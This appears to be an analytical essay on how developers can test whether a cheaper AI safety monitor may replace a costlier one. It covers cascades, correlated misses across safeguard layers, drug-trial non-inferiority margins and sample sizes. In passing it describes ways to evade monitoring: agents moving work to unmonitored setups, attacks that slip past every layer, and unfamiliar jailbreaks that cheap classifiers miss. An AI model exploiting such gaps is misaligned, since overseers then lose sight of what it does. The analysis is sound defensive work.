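These figures leave out how well random sampling catches people who send many harmful requests. The costly check misses most harmful transcripts because it never reads them, but the ones it does read are chosen at random. Someone who sends ten harmful requests, each with a 19% chance of detection, has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. A cheap check tends to miss the same sort of request every time. If it can't detect some kind of attack, a person could send a thousand requests of that kind without raising an alarm. Where one detection is enough to close an account, the developer may do better by running the cheap check on everything and keeping the costly one on a small random sample.

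The developer may also choose the 20% deliberately. If it consists of the riskiest accounts, and they send 90% of the harmful transcripts, a costly check that detects 95% of the harmful transcripts it reads would catch about 86% of the total. The result depends on the share of *harmful* transcripts that the check reads, which can be much higher or lower than its share of all traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic is outside the company's monitoring, mostly in bespoke or local setups. That gap is very small if harmful activity is spread evenly, but it would be more serious if an agent could avoid monitoring by moving its work to one of those setups.

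The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that coverage can decide the outcome. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, according to which the monitoring system OpenAI has since deployed would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The system was not running at the time, so it read none of the transcripts and its detection rate made no difference.

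By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. It then extended the requirement to every use of its stronger Astra model with tools. Rules like these set coverage separately from monitor quality. Outsiders can also test the two separately, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. The first claim they want evaluators to examine is that monitors run in all internal deployments, and the second is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment.

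### What a cascade can catch

A developer does not have to choose between running the costly check on everything and running it on a random sample. In a cascade, the cheap check decides which transcripts the costly one reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives the usual rule, which has two thresholds on the cheap check's score:

- At or below the lower threshold, the cascade clears the transcript.
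- At or above the upper threshold, it flags the transcript.
- Between the two, it passes the transcript to the costly check, whose verdict is final.

Let *h* be the share of harmful transcripts that the cheap check flags outright and *p* the share that it passes on. Let *r* be the costly check's detection rate on the harmful transcripts it receives. Then:

system detection rate = *h* + *p* × *r*

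The same formula gives the system's false alarm rate if all three quantities refer to harmless transcripts. For the cost, let *k*₁ be the price of running the cheap check on one transcript, *k*₂ the price of the costly check, and *s* the share of all traffic that the cheap check passes on:

cost per transcript = *k*₁ + *s* × *k*₂

Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful transcripts, the cheap check flags 500, sends 400 to the costly check and clears 100. If the costly check catches 360 of those 400, the system catches 860 in total, or 86%. Suppose also that the cheap check costs 1 unit per transcript, the costly check costs 100, and 8% of traffic goes to the costly check. The system then costs 9 units per transcript, compared with 100 for running the costly check on everything. If the cheap check flags 0.2% of harmless transcripts itself, and the costly check flags 5% of the harmless ones it receives,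 the system's false alarm rate is 0.2% + 8% × 5% = 0.6%.

No improvement in the costly check could raise this system's detection rate above 90%, because the costly check never receives the 100 harmful transcripts that the cheap one clears. To raise that limit, the developer has to move the lower threshold down and pay for more calls to the costly check. If this cut the number of harmful transcripts cleared from 100 to 50, and the costly check caught 45 of the 50 extra ones it received, the system would catch 90.5% of harmful transcripts. But if the share of traffic passed to the costly check rose from 8% to 20%, the cost would rise from 9 units to 21.

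A cascade also catches some harmful transcripts that the costly check would miss. Suppose the costly check, reading everything, would catch 920 of the 1,000. It would catch 90 of the 100 that the cheap check clears, so the cascade loses those 90. But it would miss 30 of the 500 that the cheap check flags outright, so the cascade gains those 30. The cascade therefore catches 920 − 90 + 30 = 860. If the cheap check cleared fewer harmful transcripts, a cascade could beat the costly check used alone, as the Gemini researchers report for theirs.

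In the formula, *r* is the costly check's detection rate on the transcripts it receives in the cascade. Using its rate on a general test set can overestimate *r*, because the costly check receives only the transcripts the cheap check could not decide about, and these may well be harder for both. In the example, the costly check detects 92% of all harmful transcripts but 90% of those it receives, and the gap could be much wider.

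In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out which cases a two-stage cascade should pass to its second model. They write the cascade's error rate as the sum of the first model's errors on the cases it keeps and the second model's errors on the cases it receives. They also cap the share of cases the second model may receive. The best rule is to pass on a case when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the extra call. Developers can't apply this rule exactly because they don't know the true chances.

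Most cascades use only the first model's confidence to decide whether to send a case to the second model, and the two-threshold rule does the same. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works as well as the best rule when the second model is about equally reliable on every case. It can fail when the second model is good at only some cases, because the cascade then sends it cases on which it does worse than the first model. It can also fail when many labels are wrong, or when the cases in use differ from those in training.

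For a safeguard, the last of these is probably the most worrying. New kinds of attack keep appearing, and a cheap check that wasn't trained on them may misclassify them with high confidence. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. On prompts from familiar collections, a cheap classifier based on word frequencies did about as well as a costlier neural network. On 3,196 harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections, the cheap stage of their cascade classified 2,307 as harmless, and sending the uncertain cases to the neural network recovered only 397 of those. The neural network alone caught 97.5% of the 3,196.

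The cascade therefore missed about 60% of the unfamiliar attacks, even though it contained a check that could catch nearly all of them. Comparing the two checks only on familiar prompts would not have revealed this. When the cheap check is the first stage of a cascade, the test should measure the share of harmful transcripts it clears at the pass rate the developer can afford, and should include kinds of attack absent from the check's training data.

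### Replacing one layer of several

Many safeguards have several layers that can each stop the same harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses the phrase "defense in depth" for a combination of model alignment, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Adding a layer can greatly reduce the share of harm missed. If two layers both read every transcript, either can flag it, and each independently misses 10% of harmful transcripts, together they miss only 10% × 10% = 1%.

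Now suppose the developer replaces the second layer with a cheap check that also misses 10%, but misses the *same* transcripts as the first layer. The system then misses 10%, ten times as many as before, although the new layer's detection rate is the same as the old one's.

The developer would not detect this by applying the previous section's tests to the two checks alone. Suppose the first layer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful transcripts. The old second layer also misses 100, but only 10 of these are among the first layer's misses. The new second layer misses exactly the same 100 as the first layer. The old and new checks each catch 900 transcripts, and they disagree on 180, split 90 to 90. The estimated difference is zero, with a 90% interval of about ±2.2 percentage points, and TOST shows equivalence at a margin of 3 points. But the whole system now catches 900 transcripts instead of 990,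 a loss of 9 percentage points.

Most real cases will fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. For two layers with the same miss rate *m*, the share of harmful transcripts that both miss is:

*m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same transcripts. When *m* is 10%, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%.

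The layers' failures are probably somewhat correlated. Some harmful transcripts are harder to recognise than others, and two checks may have learned from the same training examples or rely on the same language model. An attacker who can try repeatedly will also keep using the attacks that get past every layer.

Majhi and colleagues found that 23% of the errors made by their word-frequency classifier and their neural network on familiar prompts were shared. As they say, the two checks fail on largely different inputs, but they still failed together several times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Each check was wrong on only about 4% of prompts, so independent errors would have produced an overlap of about 2 to 4%, depending on how one counts. The count includes false alarms as well as misses, and some of the overlap may come from wrong reference labels, which count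 against both checks at once. Even so, a developer who multiplied the two error rates would have greatly underestimated how often both checks fail together.

Correlation between the layers' misses can also favor the replacement. Suppose the new second layer missed 150 of the 1,000 transcripts, but only 5 of them were among the 100 that the first layer missed. Tested alone, it would be 5 percentage points worse than the old layer and would fail a test with a margin of 5 points. But the whole system would miss 5 transcripts instead of 10. A cheap check that works quite differently from the remaining layers may therefore be more useful than a similar check that does better when tested alone.

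Comparing two checks on their own therefore does not establish whether the safeguards that contain them are equally good. To compare the safeguards, the developer needs every layer's verdicts on the same transcripts. The developer can then work out what the whole system would have done with the old layer and with the new one, set both versions to the same overall false alarm rate, and apply the paired non-inferiority test to their final verdicts. In the example, the test would have 90 discordant cases, all in favor of the old layer.

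Records from normal operation cannot supply this. In a cascade, the costly check never runs on anything the cheap check cleared, and when an early layer blocks a request, the later layers cannot check what would have followed. The developer therefore has to run every layer on every transcript in the test set, even those an earlier layer would have stopped. OpenAI already tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and collections like these could provide the transcripts.

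When any layer can raise the alarm, replacing one can change the outcome only for transcripts that all the other layers miss. In the example, these are 100 out of 1,000, and a third layer that independently missed 10% would leave about 10. A developer whose other layers are strong may therefore need thousands of harmful transcripts to find a few dozen on which the choice between the cheap check and the costly one matters.

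## Choosing the margin

The examples so far have assumed a margin of 3 or 5 points. Drug regulators have written detailed advice on how to choose one. They use two margins, one to show that a new drug works at all and a smaller one to limit how much of the established drug's benefit patients could lose. The smaller margin is the one that matters for monitors, but the usual way of calculating it gives absurd results for them, so a developer has to work it out from the harm that a worse monitor would let through.

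### M1 and M2

FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the American method for diseases that already have an effective treatment. Giving patients a placebo (an inactive treatment) would usually be unethical in these cases, so a company compares its new drug with the established one. If the new drug is 5 points worse, the company still has to work out whether those 5 points are a small part of the established drug's effect or all of it.

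M1 is the full effect over placebo that the company assumes the established drug has in the new trial. If the new drug's effect is smaller than the established drug's by less than M1, the new drug must have some effect of its own. The company estimates M1 from past placebo-controlled trials, typically using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, because too large an M1 could lead the FDA to approve an ineffective drug. If conditions have changed since those trials, the company may have to reduce M1 further. The FDA wants the company to give specific reasons for such a reduction rather than halve M1 automatically.

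M2 is the largest loss of effect that would be acceptable in medical practice. It cannot be larger than M1 and is usually much smaller. A drug that kept only a twentieth of the established drug's benefit would still have some effect, but few doctors would want to give it to someone having a heart attack.

The FDA used both margins when it evaluated reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In past trials the established drug, streptokinase, had reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. On clinical grounds, a trial of a new drug of this type had to rule out losing more than half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size, and the FDA approved the drug.

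Narrowly failing to meet M2 is less serious than failing to meet M1. A company that cannot rule out a loss of M1 has no assurance that its drug has any effect. But if M2 is 50% of the effect and the company can only rule out a loss of 52%, it may still get approval.

### The fixed-margin and synthesis methods

The reteplase calculation follows the fixed-margin method, also called the 95%-95% method because it uses two 95% confidence intervals. The company sets the margin using the interval from the past trials, then checks the interval from the new trial against that margin.

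EMA's draft guideline gives an example in which an established drug beat placebo by 13 points in past trials, with an interval from 10 to 16, so M1 is 10. If the company chooses a margin of 4, the new drug has to preserve at least (10 − 4)/10 = 60% of that benefit. In the new trial, the new drug does 5 points better than the established one, with an interval from −1 to 11. The lower end is above −4, so the new drug passes.

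The synthesis method combines the past and new results in one calculation and never sets a margin in points. The company declares only the share of the effect to preserve, *q*. Let *e* be the past effect of the established drug and *d* the estimated difference between the drugs in the new trial, new minus established. The new drug passes if:

*d* + (1 − *q*) × *e* − 1.96 × √[SE(new)² + (1 − *q*)² × SE(past)²] > 0

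SE(new) and SE(past) are the standard errors from the new trial and the past ones. In EMA's example they are 3.06 and 1.53, so the left side is 5 + 0.4 × 13 − 1.96 × 3.12, or about 4.1, and the new drug passes again.

The methods can lead to different conclusions. If the new drug had been only 1.5 points better, with the same standard errors, the lower end of its interval would have been −4.5, and it would have failed with the fixed margin of 4. It would have passed with the synthesis method, with a result of about 0.6. The fixed-margin method is stricter because it takes the pessimistic end of both intervals, although both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the unfavorable direction at once.

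The FDA prefers the fixed-margin method for showing that a drug has any effect, partly because its extra strictness makes some allowance for an established drug that works less well than it used to. It accepts the synthesis method for showing that the loss is smaller than M2. EMA points out that the synthesis method gives no margin in points, so nobody can justify the margin by explaining what a loss of that size would mean for patients, a drawback that matters more for monitors.

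### Why preserving a fraction fails for monitors

For a monitor, the equivalent of a placebo is no monitor. Suppose past tests show that a costly monitor adds between 85 and 93 points of detection over no monitor. M1 is then 85 points, and a developer who decided to preserve 60% of the effect would set the margin at 0.4 × 85 = 34 points. If the costly check actually catches 89% of harmful transcripts, a cheap check that catches 56% could pass, given a large enough test. It would miss 44%, four times as many as the costly check. Preserving half the effect, as in the reteplase trial, would raise the margin to 42.5 points.

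Using a fraction of the effect gave a sensible margin for reteplase because streptokinase's effect was small, and half of it was about one death per 100 patients. A good monitor catches most attacks, so a margin of even a modest fraction of its effect would allow many missed attacks.

In its draft, the EMA warns that a large effect over placebo does not make a large loss acceptable, and that a company can't justify a margin clinically as a fraction of the effect without considering what losing that fraction would mean. Even the FDA doesn't apply the 50% rule everywhere. For antibiotics, which tend to have large effects, a margin of 10 to 15 points is common. The FDA adds that M2 may need to be stricter when the established treatment has a large effect, because a trial of practical size can then show that the new drug preserves more of that effect.

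A developer could respond by preserving a larger fraction of the effect. Preserving 95% gives a margin of 4.25 points, and preserving 98% gives 1.7. Both fractions sound reasonable, and the past tests give the developer no basis for choosing between them.

M1 also matters less for monitors. Drug companies have to infer the effect over placebo because they can't ethically give patients a placebo. A developer can measure a monitor's effect directly on labelled transcripts, where having no monitor means catching nothing. A slightly fairer baseline is flagging 1% of transcripts at random, which would catch about 1% of the harmful ones with a 1% false alarm rate. Almost any cheap check worth testing will easily beat that.

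M1 is still useful as an upper limit when the costly check is weak. If the costly check catches only 4% of some subtle kind of sabotage and the margin is 5 percentage points, a cheap check that catches none of it could be declared non-inferior. Requiring that M2 never exceed M1 prevents this.

### A margin based on tolerable harm

A better starting point is the number of additional successful attacks that would be tolerable. Let *N* be the number of serious attempts at misuse in a year, *s* the share of the monitor's misses that the other safeguards also fail to stop, and *E* the largest tolerable number of extra successes. Then:

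margin = *E* / (*N* × *s*)

Suppose there are 1,000 serious attempts a year, the other layers stop 90% of what the monitor misses, and the developer would tolerate at most 2 extra successful attempts a year. If detection falls by one percentage point, the monitor misses 10 more attempts, of which the other layers stop 9 and 1 succeeds. The margin is therefore 2 / (1,000 × 0.10) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

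This depends on several assumptions, some of them shaky:

- **The number of attempts.** The developer knows mainly about the attempts it has detected. The number may also rise after the replacement, if attackers notice that the new check is easier to get past. With 2,000 attempts, the margin falls to 1 point.
- **The other layers.** They have to stop 90% of the attempts that the cheap check misses and the costly one would have caught. If they share the cheap check's weaknesses and stop only half of these, the margin falls to 0.4 points.
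- **The response to a flag.** The calculation assumes that every flagged attempt fails. If half of them succeed anyway because nobody reads the alert in time, a lost point of detection does half as much damage and the margin rises to 4 points. It would be perverse to accept a worse monitor for that reason, when the obvious remedy is to respond faster.
- **The test cases.** A 2-point loss on the test set has to mean a 2-point loss on real attempts, which may be harder to detect.
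- **Equal harm.** Two extra successes count the same whether they are minor intrusions or the two worst of the year.

The 2 extra successes are also an average. If attempts succeed independently, a cheap check that was worse by the full margin would allow 5 or more extra successes in about one year out of 20.

Errors in these inputs multiply. Suppose the developer thinks there could be between 500 and 2,000 attempts, and that the other layers let through between 5 and 20% of what the monitor misses. The margin could then be as large as 8 points or as small as 0.5. Under the fixed-margin method, the developer would take the pessimistic end of both ranges and use 0.5.

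That may be too strict. EFSPI's *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, a European statisticians' federation's response to the FDA's 2010 draft, likewise calls the 95%-95% method overly conservative. A developer could instead combine the uncertainties as the synthesis method does. If both ranges are 95% ranges and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.7 in each direction, and the pessimistic margin is 0.75 points. But the errors may not be independent. A new attack technique that spreads quickly could both raise the number of attempts and get past the other layers, which would be a reason to stay with 0.5 points.

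The arithmetic doesn't determine how many extra successes the developer should tolerate. EFSPI asks whether M2 should be zero when the outcome is death. With a margin of zero, the developer would have to show that the cheaper check is *better*, which may be the right standard for the most serious harms. But in the reteplase trial, the FDA accepted a margin of about one extra death per 100 patients.

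### Differences and ratios

A 2-point margin allows a larger relative increase in misses when the costly check misses fewer harmful transcripts. If the costly check misses 2% of them, the cheap check may miss up to 4%, which is twice as many. If the costly check misses 20%, the cheap check may miss up to 22%, which is only 10% more. The alternative is to set a margin on the ratio of the two miss rates. The table compares a 2-point margin with a ratio margin of 1.2, which allows up to 20% more misses.

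| Costly check misses | Limit for the cheap check, 2-point margin | Limit for the cheap check, ratio margin of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 12% | 12% |
| 20% | 22% | 24% |

If the number of attempts is known, the harm depends on the difference between the two checks' miss rates. In the earlier example, each percentage point added to the miss rate leads to one more success a year, whether the rate rises from 2 to 3% or from 20 to 21%. If the costly check misses 20%, a ratio margin of 1.2 would let the cheaper check miss up to 24%. The developer could then have 4 extra successes a year, twice the tolerable number.

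Still, the doubling should be stated openly, because "within two percentage points" sounds more reassuring than "up to twice as many successful attacks," though here they describe the same result. If the costly check misses 2% of 1,000 attempts, 20 get through to the other layers and 2 of those succeed. A cheap check at the limit of the margin would miss 4%, so 40 would get through and 4 would succeed.

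The developer also has to say whether the ratio compares detection rates or miss rates. If detection falls from 98% to 96%, the ratio of detection rates is 0.98, which makes the change look negligible, but the miss rate doubles from 2% to 4%.

As general care improved, fewer heart attack patients died, so a clot-dissolving drug that prevented the same proportion of deaths prevented fewer deaths per 100 patients. Because 2.1 points was no longer a safe value for M1, the FDA used the ratio of death rates for a later drug, tenecteplase. The established drug, alteplase, had cut the death rate to at most 0.78 of the rate on placebo. A new drug that kept half of this benefit would have a death rate of at most 0.89 of the placebo rate, so its death rate could be at most 0.89/0.78 = 1.14 times alteplase's. The trial put the upper limit of tenecteplase's death rate at 1.104 times alteplase's, and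 the FDA approved the drug.

EFSPI objected to a similar calculation in the draft. It argued that because ratios multiply, half of a ratio of 1.28 should be its square root, 1.13. The correction would hardly matter for tenecteplase, but it could be large for a monitor. Suppose a costly monitor misses 10% of attacks, compared with 100% when there is no monitor. Keeping half of the benefit by the FDA's arithmetic would let a cheap monitor miss 55%, or 5.5 times as many as the costly one. Taking the square root would let it miss about 32%, or 3.2 times as many. Neither is acceptable, so preserving a fraction of the benefit doesn't give a usable margin here even when the effect is expressed as a ratio.

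For monitors, a ratio margin is more useful than a difference margin when the test cases are easier or harder than real attacks. Suppose the costly check misses 2% of an easy test set and the cheap check misses 3%. The difference is 1 percentage point, which is within a margin of 2. If real attacks are harder and the costly check misses 20% of them, the cheap check might miss 30%, a difference of 10 points. The cheap check would have failed a ratio margin of 1.2 on the easy set, because its miss rate there was already 1.5 times the costly check's. The ratio may not stay the same on real attacks, but assuming that it will is at least as plausible as assuming that the difference will.

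A cautious developer can limit both the difference and the ratio between the two checks' miss rates. For example, the cheap check's miss rate might have to be less than 2 percentage points above the costly check's and less than 1.5 times as high. If the costly check misses 2% of harmful transcripts, the ratio is the stricter limit, and the cheap check must miss less than 3%. If the costly check misses 20%, the difference is stricter, and the cheap check must miss less than 22%.

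### Margins for false alarms and for each kind of harm

Misses and false alarms need separate margins because a one-point increase has different consequences for each. Suppose a monitor reads a million harmless transcripts a day and the reviewers could handle 500 more alarms a day than they get now. The margin on the false alarm rate is then 500 out of a million, or 0.05 points. If the developer used the 2-point margin from the detection rate instead, the cheaper check could raise 20,000 extra alarms a day and still pass.

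If a flag blocks the response, the margin depends instead on how many customers the developer is willing to refuse wrongly. This margin is needed even when both checks are set to the same nominal false alarm rate, because their true rates could differ.

The harm-based calculation also gives a different margin for each kind of harm. These figures are invented:

| Kind of harm | Attempts a year | Share of misses that other layers let through | Extra successes tolerated a year | Margin |
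|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 40,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 5 points |
| Cyberattacks | 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 2 points |
| Biological weapons | 20 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.1 points |

The figure of 0.01 means one extra success in 100 years. Scams are far more common than attempts involving biological weapons, but their margin is 50 times as large because the developer is willing to tolerate so many more successes. A single margin of 2 points would be too strict for scams and would allow one extra success with biological weapons every five years.

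Showing non-inferiority with a margin as small as 0.1 points may take more realistic test cases than the developer can ever find. The developer would then be tempted to choose a larger margin that the available cases could support.

### The regulators' rules

EMA's October 2025 draft rejects that solution. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a clinically relevant loss, it is not good practice to choose an arbitrary margin because it is achievable. The company should acknowledge that it can't demonstrate what it wanted to. The developer in the example would then use the cheap check for scams, if it passes there, and keep the costly one for anything that might involve biological weapons.

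Two rules in EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also matter for monitors. The company must declare the margin before the trial, and it may not justify a wider margin by merely assuming that the new treatment has other advantages, such as fewer side effects. As of August 2026, the guideline was still marked as a draft, with the consultation closed, so the wording could change.

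The FDA is more flexible on two of these points. It says an M2 stricter than half of the established drug's effect is unusual in large heart trials, because such a strict margin would usually make the trial too big to run. It also allows a wider M2 when a new drug has an important advantage, such as better tolerability. The EMA would consider such advantages later, when it weighs the drug's benefits against its risks, and only after the company has demonstrated them.

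The rule about assumed advantages looks like a problem for cheap checks, since the best argument for them is often that the savings can pay for wider coverage. Suppose the costly check catches 98% of the harmful transcripts it is run on, but is run on only 90% of traffic. If harm is spread evenly, it catches 88.2% of all harmful transcripts. The cheap check catches only 94%, but the developer could afford to run it on everything. It would then catch almost 6 points more than the costly check in use, even though it would fail a comparison on the same transcripts with a margin of 2 points, because there it is 4 points worse.

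The developer can get credit for wider coverage without widening the margin. Coverage affects how many attacks get through, so it isn't a separate benefit like a drug being easier to swallow. The developer can therefore define the outcome as the share of *all* harmful transcripts caught, count unread ones as missed, and keep the 2-point margin. The cheap check then passes by that standard, provided the developer runs it on every transcript.

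Widening the margin from 2 points to 5 would be riskier, because the developer might never pay for the extra coverage and could spend the savings on training the next model instead. If the cheap check replaced the costly one on the same 90% of transcripts, it would catch 84.6% of the total, a loss of 3.6 points. EMA's rule guards against relying on promised benefits like this extra coverage, and it seems right to apply it to monitors. If the check only saves money, the developer can still argue that the saving justifies a small loss, but should make that argument openly and separately from the choice of margin.

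### The objection that the margin is subjective

Drug companies and their statisticians strongly disliked M2. Huitfeldt and Hummel (2011), writing for EFSPI in *The draft FDA guideline on non-inferiority clinical trials*, called the choice of M2 subjective and probably often not well understood. They argued that meeting M1 should be enough, because the purpose of these trials is to show that a drug works. They also saw a double standard, because a company that has to use a non-inferiority trial must show that its drug preserves part of the established drug's effect, while a company that can test against placebo only has to beat placebo, even if a better treatment exists.

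Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the drug company AstraZeneca called the definition of M2 "hopelessly subjective," and that PhRMA, the industry's American lobby group, made a similar complaint. Pfizer defended clinical judgment as central to medicine and wanted companies and the FDA to agree on M2 values in an open forum. The FDA did not change its definition.

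The FDA defends M2 by arguing that companies run these trials because denying patients an effective treatment would be unethical. For the same reason, a new drug that loses most of that treatment's effect would not usually be acceptable. The guidance also cites a 1995 US government statement that new therapies for life-threatening diseases must be as effective as the approved alternatives.

The double standard is a fair criticism of drug regulation, but the argument that M1 should be enough is much weaker for monitors. When a regulator approves a somewhat less effective drug, doctors can usually still prescribe the better one, whereas a developer who replaces a costly check stops using it. If M1 were the only requirement, a developer could replace a monitor that catches 89% of attacks with one that catches 10%, because catching 10% is better than catching none.

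The complaint about subjectivity is harder to dismiss. EFSPI predicted that different companies would choose different values of M2 because they would ask different advisers. AI developers would probably do the same, and a developer that wants to save money has a reason to choose a wide margin. The harm-based calculation helps by separating the factual estimates from the value judgment. Outsiders can then challenge the claim that there are 1,000 attempts a year, or ask for evidence that the other layers stop 90% of the misses. Margins should differ, though, between developers with different traffic and safeguards.

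How many extra successful attacks to tolerate remains a judgment, and the developer is poorly placed to make it alone, since the victims of a missed cyberattack are often not its customers. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts or patient representatives about what loss would matter, especially when clinical evidence is sparse. For monitors, the closest equivalent would be consulting people who defend hospitals, banks or power grids against attack, before anyone has seen how the cheaper check performs.

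## How many test cases are needed

Once a developer has declared a margin, a short calculation gives the number of harmful transcripts the test needs. It is worth doing before collecting any transcripts, because a test that is too small will usually fail a cheap check even if that check is exactly as good as the costly one. The number is often in the thousands, and for the most serious harms it can be more than a developer can collect.

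### The planning formula

The non-inferiority test succeeds when the estimated difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above −*m*. If the two checks are equally good, estimates from repeated tests would scatter around zero, and 80% of them would be no lower than 0.84 standard errors below it. The margin *m* therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors wide for the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of success.

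With no true difference, the standard error is the square root of the discordant share divided by *n*, the number of harmful transcripts. Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = (*z* for the error level + *z* for power)² × discordant share / margin²

The two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 6.18. If the checks disagree on 10% of harmful transcripts and the margin is 2 points, the developer needs 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,546 transcripts. The table gives the number of transcripts needed for other margins at the same 10% disagreement rate.

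| Margin | Transcripts needed if there is no true loss | Transcripts needed if the true loss is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,183 | No number is enough |
| 2 points | 1,546 | 6,177 |
| 3 points | 687 | 1,545 |
| 5 points | 248 | 387 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of transcripts needed. A true loss of half the margin also quadruples it, compared with no true loss, because the margin minus the true loss replaces the margin in the formula. With a margin of 2 points and a true loss of 1, the test has to detect a difference of only 1 point. If the true loss were 1.5 points, the developer would need nearly 25,000 transcripts.

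Planning for no true loss is optimistic, because a cheap check will often be a little worse than the one it replaces. A developer who expects a loss of 1 point should use the right-hand column. If the cheap check is really 1 point better, about 690 transcripts are enough at a margin of 2 points.

Stricter standards require fewer extra test cases than one might expect. Cutting the chance of a false claim from 5% to 2.5%, as the European Medicines Agency asks, raises the number needed at a 2-point margin from 1,546 to 1,963. Also raising the power to 90% brings it to 2,627.

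By the same formula, the smallest margins in the previous section require very large samples. The margin for biological weapons was 0.1 points. If the checks disagree on 10% of harmful transcripts, the developer would need more than 600,000 of them, which would take about 30,000 years to collect at 20 attempts a year. The false alarm margin of 0.05 points is more manageable. If the checks disagree on 1% of harmless transcripts, the test needs about 247,000 of them. A busy service produces that many in hours, but the developer has to pay to run the costly check on them all.

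### Why disagreement sets the number

Detection rates don't appear in the formula, so an easier set of transcripts can require a larger sample if the checks disagree on it more often. Suppose two checks each catch half of a very hard set, but almost always the same half, so they disagree on 4% of cases. At a margin of 2 points, the developer needs 619 transcripts. If two other checks each catch 90% of an easier set but disagree on 18% of it, the developer needs 2,783.

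Only discordant cases, where the two checks disagree, can show which check is better, as in McNemar's test. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions about videos, two systems disagreed on 35 of 200 questions (17.5%). With that much disagreement, an ordinary significance test would have needed a true difference of 8.3 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Other pairs disagreed on only 2.5 to 7.5% of questions, and a 3.0-point gain in one of these pairs was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain between systems that disagreed more often.

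Running both checks on the same transcripts reduces the number of transcripts needed. If the developer tested each check on its own set, 2*p*(1 − *p*) would replace the discordant share in the formula, where *p* is the detection rate. At a 90% detection rate, this is 0.18, so each check would need 2,783 transcripts, or about 5,600 in all. The paired test needs 1,546 when the discordant share is 10%, partly because each transcript is used for both checks and partly because neither check gets a harder set.

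The discordant share is the one input the developer is unlikely to know beforehand. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for it. The share is at least the gap between the two detection rates, and at most the value it would have if the checks' results were independent. For detection rates of 90% and 88%, that means between 2% and 19.6%. If the share turns out to be 10%, planning for 19.6% could nearly double the number of test cases.

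A better approach is to measure how often the two checks disagree. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how medical researchers can do this partway through a trial by counting discordant pairs without learning which treatment is ahead. A developer could have a colleague run both checks on the first 300 harmful transcripts and report only the number of disagreements. If there are 45 rather than the expected 30, the disagreement rate is 15%, and the number of transcripts needed for a 2-point margin rises to about 2,320. Because the developer still doesn't know which check is doing better, the new target can't be a reaction to a disappointing result.

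### Singh's tables for compressed language models

Few developers have published how often two monitors disagree, but good figures exist for compressed language models. Singh used the discordant shares from the 1,707 comparisons described earlier to calculate how many test questions are needed for each of 11 families of benchmarks (standard sets of questions). The table shows the results for two families and overall, each at the median discordant share.

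| Benchmark | Discordant share | Questions at 1 point | At 2 points | At 3 points | At 2 points, without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 2,993 | 749 | 333 | 7,233 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 8,656 | 2,164 | 962 | 7,727 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 7,420 | 1,855 | 825 | 7,722 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU (the original models' median accuracy was 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU), but it needs only about a third as many questions because compression changed fewer of the answers. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark.

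The tables have one important error. Singh says the numbers give TOST an 80% chance of success when there is no true difference, but the formula behind them gives that power only to a single one-sided test, and TOST requires two. With 1,546 transcripts in the earlier example, the test against the lower limit fails 20% of the time because the estimate is too low, and the test against the upper limit fails another 20% of the time because the estimate is too high. TOST therefore succeeds only 60% of the time.

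To bring the total power back to 80%, each test may fail only 10% of the time. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, makes this adjustment for a true difference of zero. It raises the second *z* value from 0.84 to 1.28 and the requirement from 1,546 to 2,141 transcripts. Singh's figures are correct for non-inferiority but need to go up by about 39% for a claim of equivalence, which brings MMLU with a 2-point margin to about 3,000 questions.

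Most of the evaluations behind the tables were too small to show either equivalence or a significant difference. Among the older compressed models, mostly made by volunteers, 4.9% of comparisons showed equivalence at a margin of 2 points, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and the other 69% showed neither. Among newer models from a single company, 78% of comparisons showed neither, because there were fewer real differences to find and the tests were still too small to establish equivalence.

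Developers of monitors should not copy these numbers, because a compressed model is a near-copy of its original, whereas a probe and a prompted language model work quite differently and will probably disagree more. Even for compressed models, the share of disagreements varies widely. In a quarter of the MMLU comparisons it was about 26% or higher, which raises the requirement at 2 points to at least 4,005 questions. Singh advises cautious planners to use the higher figure, and to measure the share themselves for any benchmark missing from the tables.

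### When harmful cases are rare

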